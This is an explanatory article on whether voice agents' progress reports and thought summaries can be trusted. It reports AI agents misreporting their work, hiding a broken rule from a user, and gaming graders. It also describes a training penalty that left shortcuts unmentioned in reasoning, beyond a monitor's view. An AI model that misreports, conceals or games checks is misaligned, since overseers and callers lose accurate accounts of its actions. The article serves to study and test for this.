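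Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention, and that someone reading the reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

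The penalty on the reasoning had this effect because a model can avoid it equally well by no longer taking shortcuts or by taking them without writing about them. Google gives this case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

That policy can't protect speech in the same way, because speech is what the user receives, and a company that trains a voice model has to reward some spoken replies over others. If raters give low scores to calls in which the model admits "I only compared four of the hotels", the model could earn better scores by comparing all twelve or by leaving out the admission, which takes less work. It is unclear whether Extended Thinking's training creates this incentive, but a developer has good reason to trust the thought summaries more than the speech when the two disagree.

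### Agents that misreport their work

*Why do models task game*, a study on the AI Alignment Forum, examines text agents that cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. It focuses on DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese language model. When the agents misrepresented their work, their written reasoning often contained no plan to deceive. A typical line was "Let me summarize what I've done." A monitor searching such reasoning for signs of dishonesty would find nothing, even though the report was false.

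The study leaves open how much of this is deliberate. The model may have learned to write reports that sound complete, which produces false statements without any intention to mislead. Across many models, those that cheated more as agents were also more likely to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as one about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. This is weak evidence for a general habit of this kind, but both behaviours could have a common cause, such as the priorities of the company that made the model.

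This matters for progress reports because Extended Thinking has to say something like "Let me summarize what I've done" several times during a long request. If the habit carried over to speech, the model could falsely tell a caller that it had compared twelve hotels, without ever reasoning about whether to lie.

*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes another case, involving a text agent from an official Kaggle and Google tutorial, running on Gemini 3. After a tool returned an unexpected response, the agent recognised in its reasoning that its instructions contained a clear rule and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway and hid this from the user, but wrote about hiding it in its reasoning. Nobody had tried to trick the agent into misbehaving.

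A commenter on *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* disputed this interpretation, arguing that the instructions were unclear. In one version of the test, the agent was instructed to use a second agent "to generate Python code" that calculates a converted amount. Generating code doesn't require running it or returning a number, so the second agent may have followed the instructions exactly. In another version, the commenter found the instructions vague about when the main agent should stop and alert the user. This criticism weakens the claim that the model was scheming, but it has less force against the finding that the account given to the user left out something in the reasoning.

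The two cases show why developers might read thought summaries but not rely on them. A summary might have exposed the Gemini agent if it kept the relevant sentence. It would probably not have exposed the DeepSeek agents, because their reasoning revealed little. The log of tool calls is better evidence in both cases because it records what the agents did.

### Whether the findings apply to Extended Thinking

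Findings about text models may not carry over to voice models. A text agent usually writes one long report after the work, while Extended Thinking gives short reports during it. A short report contains fewer claims that could be false, but the model has to give it before it has all the results, and a caller can't reread it or compare it with a later one.

The risk also depends on the design of Extended Thinking, which is unknown. If one network reasons and another speaks, the second may receive only part of the reasoning and fill the gaps with plausible statements. The caller would then hear false reports even though neither network had reasoned about deceiving anyone. If one network does both, it has the reasoning available when it speaks, and false reports would more likely come from habits learned in training.

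The closest evidence from voice agents comes from another company's model. In the Spanish freight test, OpenAI's GPT-Live often mentioned compensation that its tool had not recorded. The test compared the model's speech with the tool's records, not with its hidden reasoning, so it is better evidence of false claims about results than of false claims about work in progress.

Google and Artificial Analysis have published scores for Extended Thinking, but none of them measures whether the model's progress reports match its reasoning. For example, an agent could complete every τ-Voice task and still misreport how it completed each one.

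### How a developer could test it

Developers can test whether the model reports checks it didn't make, even without access to the raw thoughts. They could give the model a policy tool that returns an error in half of the calls, then count how often the model still says it has read the policy after an error. They could also interrupt a long hotel search to ask "Which ones have you checked so far?" and compare the answer with the log.

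Detecting hidden influences requires a different test, in which the developer sends the same difficult request many times and, in half of the trials, adds a note to the customer's record that suggests a particular answer. If the note changes the model's answers but the thought summaries rarely mention it, the summaries don't fully explain how the model decides. The test can't show whether the raw thoughts also left out the note or only the summaries did.

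A small test can easily miss rare errors. If a fraction *p* of calls contains a false report, the chance of finding none in *n* independent calls is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this probability is about 5%. A developer who reviews 300 calls without finding a false report can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. At a company that handles 10,000 calls a day, almost 100 callers a day could still hear one.

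### The model card

Google publishes basic information about each model's design and testing in documents called model cards. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists one card for the whole Gemini 3.8 Audio family, which was updated on 24 September 2026, nine days after launch. The card covers Gemini 3.8 Live, Extended Thinking and two speech synthesis models, Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS.

Because the card covers more than one model, it is important to check which model each safety result refers to. A speech synthesis model has no reasoning to misreport, and even a result for Gemini 3.8 Live might not apply to Extended Thinking, because the two reason differently. Tests for harmful content also don't measure whether a model reports its reasoning accurately. A filter for dangerous or offensive speech would let through "I've checked all twelve hotels" whether or not it was true, because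 the sentence itself is harmless.

Google has published a more relevant kind of assessment for another model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an alignment assessment with a section on specification gaming, cheating and overreach. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose, such as by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. According to Google's October account, Argon in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. A similar assessment of Extended Thinking would need to cover its speech as well as its actions, because a caller can judge the model only by what it says.

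### What the SynthID watermark proves

When Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Wu and Ding wrote that all of its audio carries a SynthID watermark. SynthID, Google's method for marking AI-generated content, adds a signal that listeners can't hear but software can detect. Google very likely marks the speech of the 3.8 models in the same way.

Wu and Ding present the watermark as a way to help prevent misinformation. It can help when the deception is about who is speaking, such as when someone circulates an AI-generated recording as a politician's real voice. It can't show that a statement is false when it comes from a voice agent that callers already know is an AI. "Your flight is booked" would carry the same watermark whether the booking had succeeded, failed or never started.

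In a dispute, a customer might have a recording of a shop's agent promising a refund. The watermark could support the claim that an AI system generated the voice, but the shop would need its log of tool calls to find out whether the agent had checked the policy before making the promise.
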